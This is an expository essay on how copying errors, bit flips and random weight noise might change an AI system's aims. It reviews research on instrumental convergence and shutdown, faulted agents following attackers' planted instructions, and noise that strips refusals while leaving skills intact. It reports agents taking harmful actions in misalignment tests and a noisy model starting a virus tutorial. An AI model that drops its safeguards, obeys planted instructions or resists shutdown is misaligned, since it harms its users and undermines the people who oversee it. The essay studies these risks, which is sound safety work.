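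He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. A machine with a limited task could avoid any side effects its operators had not approved, without a description of what people fear most. Reversing its goal might still make it destructive, but would not direct it toward the worst outcomes. He also suggests that people who label examples for a machine could give death and anything worse the same label.

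OpenAI's labelers did roughly the opposite. Their instructions singled out explicit text as especially bad, which helped the reward model identify it. If they had treated all unsuitable text alike, the reversed model might have written something merely gloomy. But the normal model would also have been trained less strongly to avoid explicit text in particular, which is a drawback of separation when nothing goes wrong.

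Separation makes mutants less dangerous, but not necessarily rarer. An error can still reverse a probe's preference for interesting planets, even if the probe knows nothing about harm. Yudkowsky accepts that separation can't prevent ordinary catastrophes, because any machine powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it.

### Whether a mutant would still copy itself

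If the planner controls copying, a probe that seeks harm will make copies only if they serve its altered goal. The main reason to think they would is Bostrom's argument that very different goals call for many of the same means. This idea, called instrumental convergence, goes back to a 2008 paper by Omohundro. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists survival, resources, information and preserving one's own goals among the usual candidates for such means.

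A normal probe has a reason to check its offspring for errors, because one with a different goal may work against it. A mutant has the same reason to protect its altered goal and pass it on accurately. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a fixed reward in each. For any set of rewards, they compare the best strategies under every way of distributing those rewards among the states.

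Suppose a probe can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle into one of three activities. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Switching off has the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. With 999 activities, switching off would be best in only one case in 1,000. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour staying on and keeping options open.

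The theorem about shutdown assumes an agent that acts perfectly, always knows which state it is in, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks and learned behaviour seldom fit these assumptions. A 2022 sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the theorem to many agents that don't act perfectly, but neither result is about self-copying.

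Thorstad objects that such theorems ignore the people who design an agent's rewards, who would not choose them at random. This objection is weaker for copying errors, since nobody chooses them. But Thorstad also discusses a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, if we assume little about the designers, only a few means are convergent: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Copying could plausibly count as leaving less to chance, because a second probe can continue the work if the first hits a rock.

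Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a means that serves one goal can conflict with another. A mutant that still cared about a limit on the number of probes might stop copying itself even if more copies would help it cause harm. Tarsney, who partly defends convergence, finds that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For instance, a probe with enough metal for one copy could build a telescope instead, and which choice gives it more power may depend on its goals. He thinks convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, as a probe in an empty galaxy might.

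We can learn more about a mutated probe from its particular error than from randomly chosen goals. Flipping one bit can change w = 1.0 into only 32 other values. With any of these except infinity, the probe still wants discoveries, so it keeps most of its parent's reasons to make copies. The probe with w = −1 has a further reason, because more copies can cause more harm. A probe with w = 1.5 might make fewer copies if mining for metal counts as harm.

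Reversing the other term could have the opposite effect. If a probe's only goal is to make discoveries, reversing that goal makes it seek as few as possible. It can do this by switching itself off, which would end its line. But if it also counts other probes' discoveries, it has a reason to multiply and stop those probes.

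## Random bit flips in language-model agents

A sign flip reverses the imaginary probe's goal because one number in its goal code has a clear meaning. A language model's weights contain no such number, because everything the model does depends on billions of them. Engineers have injected millions of faults into running models, mostly to find out how reliable the hardware needs to be. Most single flips make little or no difference, and some make the model produce gibberish. But *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault that left an agent about as good at its tasks as before and more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

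### One weight, sixteen bits

Many language models store each weight in 16 bits, divided into a sign bit, an exponent and a fraction like the 32-bit weight w in the probe's goal code. The format called float16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and subtracts 15 from the exponent instead of 127. Another common format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, and subtracts 127 as the 32-bit format does. It can store much larger numbers than float16, but less precisely. A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14 (01110) in float16 and 126 (01111110) in bfloat16. Flipping one bit changes it as follows:

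| Flipped bit | New value in float16 | New value in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Another exponent bit | 0.002, 0.03, 0.125 or 1 | Between 3 × 10^-20 and 1 |
| Fraction | Between 0.5005 and 0.75 | Between 0.504 and 0.75 |

A layer of the network multiplies thousands of inputs by weights and adds up the results. If one weight changes from 0.5 to 0.75, or even to −0.5, the sum usually changes little because the other terms stay the same. If the weight becomes 10^38, its term is far larger than the rest. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced a fault of this kind through a model. The fault corrupted one column of numbers in the layer's output and then the entire output of the next layer.

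Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped chosen bits in the 32-bit numbers that a graphics processor was using to run small models. Flipping the top exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with under 1% for the lowest bits. Flipping the adjacent sign bit did far less harm, because later steps in the network rescale the numbers, which often hides a change of sign.

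In a goal table, the sign bit is the dangerous one because flipping it can reverse a goal. A random flip is very unlikely to reverse a language model's aims as neatly, because a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

The number format also affects how many errors a model survives. Sun and colleagues found float16 the most resilient of three floating-point formats and bfloat16 the least. Models compressed to 8-bit or 4-bit integers were more resilient still and kept nearly all their accuracy, because an integer format has no exponent. If eight bits cover the range from −1 to 1, one flip can't move a weight by more than 1. A format that keeps damaged models working improves reliability, but it also gives any change in their aims a better chance of surviving.

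### How often a flip matters

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, Google's Gemma-7B and a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek on thirteen tasks covering reasoning, several languages, mathematics and programming. In each trial, they flipped one random bit, either in a stored weight or in a number partway through a calculation. They ran ten trials per question.

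When a weight was wrong from the time the model began reading the question, accuracy fell by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points across the three models and thirteen tasks. The largest fall was on a set of programming problems, from 42.4% to 38.2%.

The results for individual bits suggest that the small average loss comes from a few very harmful flips, rather than from slight harm by every flip. Undamaged, Phi answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. With the top exponent bit flipped in one of its calculations, it answered only 63% correctly, while flips at all other bit positions left it above 80%.

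Chai and colleagues found that, across six models, 78% of runs with one fault produced exactly the same output as the undamaged model. The rest crashed or produced different text. With eight faults, only 14% of runs were unaffected. Most crashes came from corrupted memory addresses and similar errors in the running program. An error in a stored weight should crash the program less often, because a weight isn't an address.

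The effect of a fault also depends on its location. Language models pass their calculations through a stack of similar blocks, and later blocks can partly correct errors from earlier ones. Phi, which has 32 blocks, scored 81% to 82% on a set of science questions with faults in the first 29 blocks, and about 80% with faults in the last three. Within the last block, the most sensitive part is the down-projection, which condenses a long list of numbers into a shorter one and so concentrates any error. Faults there reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 82% to 72%.

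The effect of a temporary fault depends on when it occurs. In multiple-choice tasks, the first word the model writes determines the answer, so a later fault has almost no effect. In longer answers, the model recovers less often from early faults than from late ones. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one maths problem. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that these two steps produced words, such as numbers, that the rest of the reasoning depended on. An inherited error in a weight would be present at every step, including the critical ones.

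Much heavier damage can also leave a model working. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the main weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, as 8-bit integers and gave each bit a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or about 200,000 flips per trial. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but in 26 it rose above 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442. This test measures whether a model can still predict text, but it could easily miss a change in what the model does for its users.

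Bit flips are also a simplified model of faulty hardware. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors caused by simulated faults in a graphics processor's circuits. Other faults turned numbers into zero, infinity or values that weren't numbers. Single-bit flips are probably a better model of a miscopied weight than of a defective chip.

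### What damaged models write

A language model damaged by bit errors can still write fluently while reasoning badly. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on competition maths problems and programming tasks at bit error rates from 10^-12 to 10^-4. It sorted the corrupted answers into four types: meaningless strings, text that drifts between languages, fluent text with faulty logic, and answers that stop too early.

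At the lowest error rates, most of the corrupted maths answers were fluent but illogical. As the rate rose, language drift and early stopping appeared, and meaningless strings eventually became the most common failure. The change was abrupt in programming, where most corrupted answers had faulty logic at error rates up to 10^-9 and all were meaningless above that. In a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, a rate of 10^-9 means about 110 wrong bits.

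Sun and colleagues also found that most of the wrong answers to maths problems were readable, except in one model with corrupted weights. In one case, a plus sign became a minus sign partway through the working, which led to a wrong answer. Flips that affected only fraction bits never produced garbled text. These readable errors resemble silent data corruption in ordinary programs. They are no evidence of a new aim, because the model is still working on the problem.

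Language drift comes a little closer to a change of behaviour. Huang and colleagues noticed that the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data. The fault seems to have moved the model from one learned pattern of output to another, somewhat as male splicing of *fruitless* makes a female fly court like a male. However, many of the drifting answers that Wen and colleagues saw mixed languages, which looks more like damage than a clean switch.

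### Agents with a damaged weight

All these experiments end with the model's answer. An agent also uses tools, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Its mistakes can therefore have consequences, but it also has a chance to correct them.

Rubey and colleagues ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks, including more than 2,400 runs without faults and more than 4,300 with them. For each faulty run, they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits. The weight stayed wrong for the whole run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally. They flipped two bits because the memory of modern graphics processors can repair a single flip. Common kinds of error-correcting memory can detect but not repair a double flip, so a well-run system would often detect the fault and reload the model.

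The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and some tests also used Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B. There were three benchmarks:

- **HomeBench** asks a model to turn requests into commands for devices in a smart home.
- **AgentDojo** gives an agent tasks that require tools, and hides an attacker's instructions in the material it reads along the way.
- **Agentic Misalignment** puts an agent in invented situations where it could decide to do something harmful.

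On HomeBench, faults reduced Qwen3.6's accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4%. Its average output length rose by 51%, mostly because of what Rubey and colleagues call token storms, in which a model repeats a single token until it reaches its limit. On AgentDojo, token storms occurred in 11.3% of faulty runs with Qwen3.6, 4.8% with Granite and 1.3% with Qwen3.8, and no agent completed its task after a token storm.

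Agents sometimes recovered from malformed tool calls, which are requests that a tool can't process. Some agents noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, while others checked the request against the tool's instructions and corrected it. The two Qwen models completed the task in about a quarter of the cases with malformed calls, and Granite did so in 3.3%. Malformed calls were much more common with Qwen3.8 (61.4%) than with Qwen3.6 (11.0%) or Granite (2.3%). Rubey and colleagues give no figures for undamaged models, so the faults may not have caused some of these errors.

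The most worrying errors occurred in a few runs where the agent wrote fluently and issued a valid but wrong command. One agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third escalated a problem to the wrong place. A check that only confirms commands are valid would miss all three. Each error was a single bad action, though, and a value mutant would have to pursue a different outcome consistently.

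Planning may be especially fragile. *CREATE* (2026) tested embodied agents, such as robots, in which a language model makes the plans and a separate controller carries them out. The planner was highly susceptible to errors, while the controller's success rate dropped noticeably only when about one bit in 10,000 was wrong. An error in a similar planner on a probe might therefore often ruin its planning rather than give it a competent plan for something else.

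### One fault, replayed

Rubey and colleagues took one randomly drawn fault that had caused Qwen3.6 to follow an attacker's instructions, and ran the same damaged model on all their AgentDojo tasks. It followed planted instructions in 43% of cases, compared with 31% for the undamaged model, but it completed 58% of its users' tasks, compared with 56%. On tasks that use the messaging service Slack, it followed planted instructions in 92% of cases, compared with 57% for the undamaged model.

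Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing a viable mutant with changed behaviour. Two flipped bits among billions of weights seem to have changed whose instructions the agent follows without making it less competent. The agent doesn't reproduce, but anyone who copied the damaged weights would also copy the fault, and tests of how well the copies did their jobs would not, on their own, reveal it.

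The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. Some of the increase could also be due to chance. The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 tasks. If so, and if the runs were independent, two equally susceptible models would differ by at least 12 points about one time in 13. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

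The averages over many different faults show no general loss of resistance to attackers. Each pair of figures gives the rate without faults and then with them:

| Measure | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | Granite4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the user's task | 56.0% → 52.3% | 51.0% → 57.0% | 32.0% → 28.4% |
| Followed planted instructions | 32.7% → 32.5% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 51.3% → 49.7% |
| Took a harmful action | 33.3% → 42.2% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

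The figures for planted instructions cover only runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault, so broken agents don't make the faults look safer than they are.

A minority of faults could be dangerous even though the average barely changed. If one fault in ten raised the rate by 12 points and the others had no effect, the average would rise by only 1.2 points, about as much as these averages moved. Other faults might also make an agent more resistant and cancel the increase. To find out, researchers would have to replay many randomly chosen faults, including ones that had caused no failure, and compare the results with repeated runs of the undamaged model.

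With faults, harmful actions rose by nine percentage points in Qwen3.6 and fell slightly in the other two models. Judging by the percentages, each model appears to have had only about 90 runs with faults and fewer without, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Qwen3.8's success rate on AgentDojo tasks also rose by six points with faults. Random damage is unlikely to improve an agent that much, which suggests that these rates can vary by several points by chance.

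### A lost restraint or a new aim

An agent that follows planted instructions no longer acts only on its user's wishes, which is closer to losing a restraint than to gaining an aim. The agent also fails Armstrong's test for a new aim, because the outcome depends on what the attacker wrote. If an attacker asks for money in one message and a password in another, the same damaged agent might try to provide both. With no planted message, it would do its job.

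The undamaged Qwen3.6 also followed planted instructions in almost a third of cases, so the fault seems to have weakened a resistance to them that was already unreliable. The undamaged model also took the harmful actions in a third of runs, so even a real increase would be an existing tendency becoming more frequent.

Losing a restraint could still make a probe dangerous. Suppose probes are designed to obey only signed messages from their builders, but one inherits an error that makes it obey any message. It would keep surveying planets and copying itself, and anyone who could send messages to its descendants could control them.

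### Faults during training

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults while small language models were being trained, whereas the experiments described so far damaged finished models. In their bit-by-bit tests, they trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps and disturbed its matrix calculations in about one step in ten, a far higher rate than in real data centres.

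When one bit position was flipped at a time, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected how well the trained model predicted text. Flipping the highest exponent bit produced invalid numbers. In other runs, however, faults always led to different weights from those of an otherwise identical run without faults, often with no loss of accuracy. Error-correcting memory would not prevent this, because it protects stored numbers and not the calculations.

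A probe that trained its offspring from scratch could therefore pass on correct reward code and still produce a planner with different weights. Altenbernd and colleagues did not test whether the models behaved differently in other ways. Different weights alone are weak evidence of different aims, because fault-free training runs that start from different random numbers also end with different weights.

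## Random noise across a language model's weights

A fault in a single weight usually changes a language model very little. Other experiments add a small random number to every weight, then test the model's skills and its refusals separately. This resembles the damage from storing every weight slightly inaccurately, rather than from miscopying an occasional bit. Like tests of mutational robustness in programs, these experiments estimate how many slightly altered versions still work.

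### Refusals that hold and then collapse

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, began this work with four open chat models, LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with seven or eight billion weights. They drew a random number for every weight and scaled the numbers so that, in each layer, the noise was as large overall as the weights. They then added a fraction α of it:

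new weights = trained weights + α × scaled noise

If a layer's weights are typically about 0.02 in size, α = 0.1 changes each by about 0.002. Peng and colleagues varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps, where a negative α subtracts the noise instead of adding it. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. They searched its answers for stock refusal phrases to measure its unsafe-answer rate, which is the share of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing.

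Small amounts of noise barely changed the rate. Past a certain amount, it rose almost all at once, until the models no longer refused. Peng and colleagues called the flat region the "safety basin". All four models had one, though its width and depth varied. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. Skills seemed to change more gradually. LLaMA2's scores in three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, drifted as the noise grew, and one noisy version did slightly better than the original on US foreign policy.

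A search for refusal phrases finds none in gibberish, so it can't distinguish a broken model from one that complies with requests. Peng and colleagues therefore also measured LLaMA2's perplexity, which is low when text is fluent. Perplexity stayed low for α between −0.4 and 0.4, including at values where the model had stopped refusing.

With noise added at α = −0.25, LLaMA2 still worked out that a company spending $8,000 one year and half as much the next had spent $12,000. But when asked for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses, it began to write one. The tutorial was fluent but hardly useful, since its first step was to identify the needs of the people the reader was trying to help. The noise had removed the model's refusal without making it much of a danger. At +0.25, the same noise with the opposite sign, the model refused to write the tutorial but said the spending question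 was unclear. At −0.5 and +0.5 it wrote nonsense.

Noise can also strengthen a restraint. Some attack prompts that worked on the original LLaMA2 and Vicuna failed on slightly noisy versions, probably because the attackers had tuned the prompts to the original models.

Text outside the weights can also help preserve refusals. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Peng and colleagues gave each model a safety score, which was 100 minus its average percentage of unsafe answers across the range of noise. An older version of Mistral scored 74 with its default system prompt, which asks for care and respect, and 21 without it. LLaMA2 lost only about five points without its prompt. A probe with a written charter might keep some of its restraints when its weights are noisy, as long as the copier reproduces the charter correctly.

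### Whether skills collapse too

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that skills can have basins too. They tested newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusals. As the noise increased, each ability stayed nearly constant and then collapsed. Larger models had larger basins, and a Qwen model with only half a billion weights declined smoothly instead. This is better evidence about skills than the study by Peng and colleagues, which tested one model's skills in three exam subjects.

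The shape of the curve depends partly on the scoring. Chen and colleagues saw basins when they marked finished answers right or wrong, but smooth curves when they used the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers. A smooth change in probabilities can produce an abrupt change in answers if the model always writes its most likely word, as it did in Peng and colleagues' tests. If noise lowers a model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal from 95% to 60%, the model still refuses, but at 40% it may comply. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because inside a basin the wording of answers often changed considerably while the final answer stayed correct.

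Whether noise disables refusals before skills depends on the model. In Llama and Qwen, refusals withstood about as much noise as general knowledge did, and more than programming did. In Mistral, refusals failed with much less noise than general knowledge did. Of the three, Mistral is therefore the most likely to stop refusing but remain competent when noise is added.

### A gradual rise in unsafe answers

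Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found that safety declined gradually as noise increased, whereas Peng and colleagues had found a sudden drop. They added noise of three strengths (σ) to every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured its accuracy on 11 tasks, and gave it harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. They counted unsafe answers in three ways, using Llama Guard 3 (a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe), HarmBench's own classifier, and a search for refusal phrases.

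| Noise (σ) | Perplexity | Accuracy | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | Unsafe (HarmBench) | Unsafe (no refusal phrase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 11.0% | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.3% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 22.3% | 16.7% | 28.3% |

The strongest noise reduced the share of harmful requests without an unsafe answer from 91.7% to 77.7%, as judged by Llama Guard. This is a relative loss of 15%, compared with 12% for accuracy, which fell by eight points. Judged by the HarmBench classifier, the relative loss in the share without an unsafe answer was only 7%. The unsafe-answer rate more than doubled by Llama Guard's count, but comparing that increase with the drop in accuracy exaggerates how fragile refusals are relative to skills, because the unsafe-answer rate counts failures while accuracy counts successes.

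One study probably found a gradual decline and the other a sudden collapse partly because they tested different ranges of noise. Peng and colleagues increased the noise until the models wrote nonsense, whereas Llama-3 kept almost nine-tenths of its accuracy under Liu and colleagues' strongest noise. Liu and colleagues may have seen only the beginning of a collapse. This is hard to check by overlaying the two curves, because σ here can't be the size of the noise in the same units as the weights. Adding numbers around 2 to weights that are mostly far below 1 would destroy the model.

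The requests also differed. Peng and colleagues' undamaged models answered at most 2.5% of the full AdvBench set, while the undamaged Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to about a tenth of the HarmBench requests. If HarmBench contains more borderline requests, some refusals would fail with little noise and others only with much more, which would produce a slope. Peng and colleagues' steps of 0.05 in α could also make a short slope look vertical. The counting method is unlikely to be the main reason, since Liu and colleagues also found a slope when counting by refusal phrases.

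At σ = 2, Llama-3's perplexity was two and a half times its normal value, so some of its answers may have been garbled. The three methods of counting unsafe answers can disagree widely on garbled text. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues reduced another model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, to 4-bit numbers throughout, and its perplexity rose above 3,000. The HarmBench classifier counted none of its answers as unsafe, Llama Guard counted 72%, and the search for refusal phrases counted all of them.

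With noise of σ = 2, Qwen2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 31% to 39% when measured with Llama Guard, but fell from 30% to 25% when measured with the HarmBench classifier. The real increase in usable harmful answers for Llama-3 is therefore probably closer to the six points found with HarmBench than to the 14 points found with Llama Guard.

After 100 more steps of safety training, Llama Guard classified 10.7% of Llama-3's answers as unsafe at σ = 2, less than half the earlier figure. At σ = 3 its figure jumped to 38.0%, while the HarmBench classifier's fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.3%. Perplexity had reached 64 by then, so much of the jump may come from Llama Guard flagging garbled text as unsafe.

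### Noisy models that do better

Random noise can also improve a model's score. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often this happens with a quantity they call solution density:

δ(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

Here θ is the list of trained weights, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, s is the score on a task, and m is the required gain. If a model solves 60% of a set of problems and 30 of 100 noisy versions solve at least 65%, the density for a gain of five points is 0.3.

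Gan and Isola made 500 noisy versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the model with half a billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

These shares include versions that only matched the original. If noise corrected as many answers as it spoiled, about half the versions would do at least as well as the original, so 64% is mostly evidence that noise this small rarely harms the largest model. But the share that improved clearly, by five points for example, also grew with model size. Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of better solutions, while for small models a better solution is a needle in a haystack.

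Most of the improved versions are specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy versions on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and calculated

D = 1 − the average correlation between rankings on different tasks

D would be 0 if the same versions did best at everything and 1 if the rankings were unrelated. D rose with model size. This alone is weak evidence of specialisation, because rankings produced by luck would also be unrelated. Better evidence comes from RandOpt, a method in which Gan and Isola used 200 practice problems to pick the best of thousands of noisy versions, then tested those on new problems. Even the single best version usually kept much of its advantage, so the differences were not all luck.

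RandOpt normally has the 50 best versions vote on each answer. With a three-billion-weight Qwen model, this corrected the format of answers that were already right on 19.0% of the GSM8K test problems and solved another 12.3% that the original model had got wrong. It lost 0.7% of the problems. About three-fifths of the gain therefore came from formatting, such as putting the answer after the required marker.

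In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains without changing any weights. They gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some words and word pieces over others, then selected the best versions and let them vote as before. On harder mathematics problems, this raised a seven-billion-weight OLMo model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of versions with noisy weights. With 5,000 versions each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting, though they do not rule out useful structure near the trained weights.

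Their objection matters less for a probe, because an offspring with noisy weights is a single model, not a committee of 50. The finding that a high share of individual noisy versions work as well as the original still stands. But if a random bias toward certain words can raise a mathematics score as much as noise throughout the network, a higher score is poor evidence that a version has changed deeply.

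### Behaviours that noise rarely produces

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, extended the search from skills to ways of answering. For each of 18 models from seven families, they made 300 noisy versions at each of several noise strengths. They kept the 20 that did best on a short test and retested them on new items. A version counted as an expert if it remained fluent and scored at least 0.10 higher than the original, where 1 is a perfect score.

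They found experts on GSM8K in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested versions were experts, but the share ranged from 87% in two Qwen models to 3% or less in ten of the 18. Six of the eight models above 3% were Qwen models. The largest of those six, with 27 billion weights, had only 12%, perhaps because a strong model has little room to improve. Gan and Isola measured the growth of solution density within a single Qwen family, so the trend may be less clear in other models. Qwen models also gained the most from training with random rewards, and Gan and Isola suggest that thickets may partly explain such gains.

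Gröger and colleagues then searched for nine behaviours. Four were ways of answering (in French, in bullet points, as a pirate and as a grumpy critic). The other five were copying the input, repeating its last word, echoing it under a certain condition, applying a letter cipher and applying a table of words. Only 1.3% of the retested versions were experts. They appeared in 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, all involving copying, echoing or bullet points.

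The random search succeeded less often when a behaviour required a more precise change to the model. To measure this precision, Gröger and colleagues trained a small, fixed list of numbers for each behaviour, which they added to the output of each layer. They then varied the strength and direction of this addition and measured how much of that range kept at least half the effect. The search never found an expert in the quarter of cases with the narrowest ranges, but succeeded 17% of the time in the widest quarter. French, the pirate and the grumpy critic had the narrowest ranges, and no model had an expert in any of them.

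The pirate and the critic are the closest these studies come to a change of character. The search covered at least 5,400 noisy versions, or 300 for each of the 18 models. If noise produced a passable pirate once in 1,000 tries, about five should have appeared. However, the first test had only 32 items and could have missed some. The result doesn't put a similar limit on changes of character in general, because there are countless other characters.

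### Near the model but hard to reach by chance

The missing pirates exist close to the original models. Gröger and colleagues brought out all three of these behaviours to some degree by training small additions to the models, without altering the existing weights. Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model on harmful examples for only ten steps, then moved the original weights in the same direction. The model soon stopped refusing most harmful requests but kept its general knowledge and its ability in mathematics and programming. A competent model without the restraint therefore also exists near the original.

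Random noise seldom changes the weights in that way. Chen and colleagues estimated with 99% confidence that, for the same Qwen model, more than 90% of random directions left refusals unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This is partly because the model has so many weights. In a model with n weights, the part of a random change that lies along any one chosen direction is typically about 1/√n of the whole, or about one part in 84,000 for seven billion weights. Noise can still produce a behaviour that many different directions lead to, such as better formatting, but usually not one that needs a particular combination of changes.

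The variants that noise produces also depend on training. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then added noise to their weights. Noisy versions of a network trained on several kinds of curve, including waves and straight lines, produced many different continuations, and some continued a new straight line better than the original network did. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, and its noisy versions differed very little. By analogy, random noise might produce few other purposes in a planner trained for a single mission, but many in a model trained on the writing of millions of people.

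So v, the fraction of errors that leave a machine viable, could be high for large models when the noise is slight, at least in terms of competence. The experiments don't measure d, the fraction of those viable machines that have a new aim. They test skills, refusals and manners of answering, and none shows random noise giving a model a new long-term aim. Most would also have missed such a change because they score single answers, and a model could solve a mathematics problem or refuse a harmful request whatever its long-term aim. To look for new aims, researchers would have to run many noisy models as agents and apply Armstrong's test to each.
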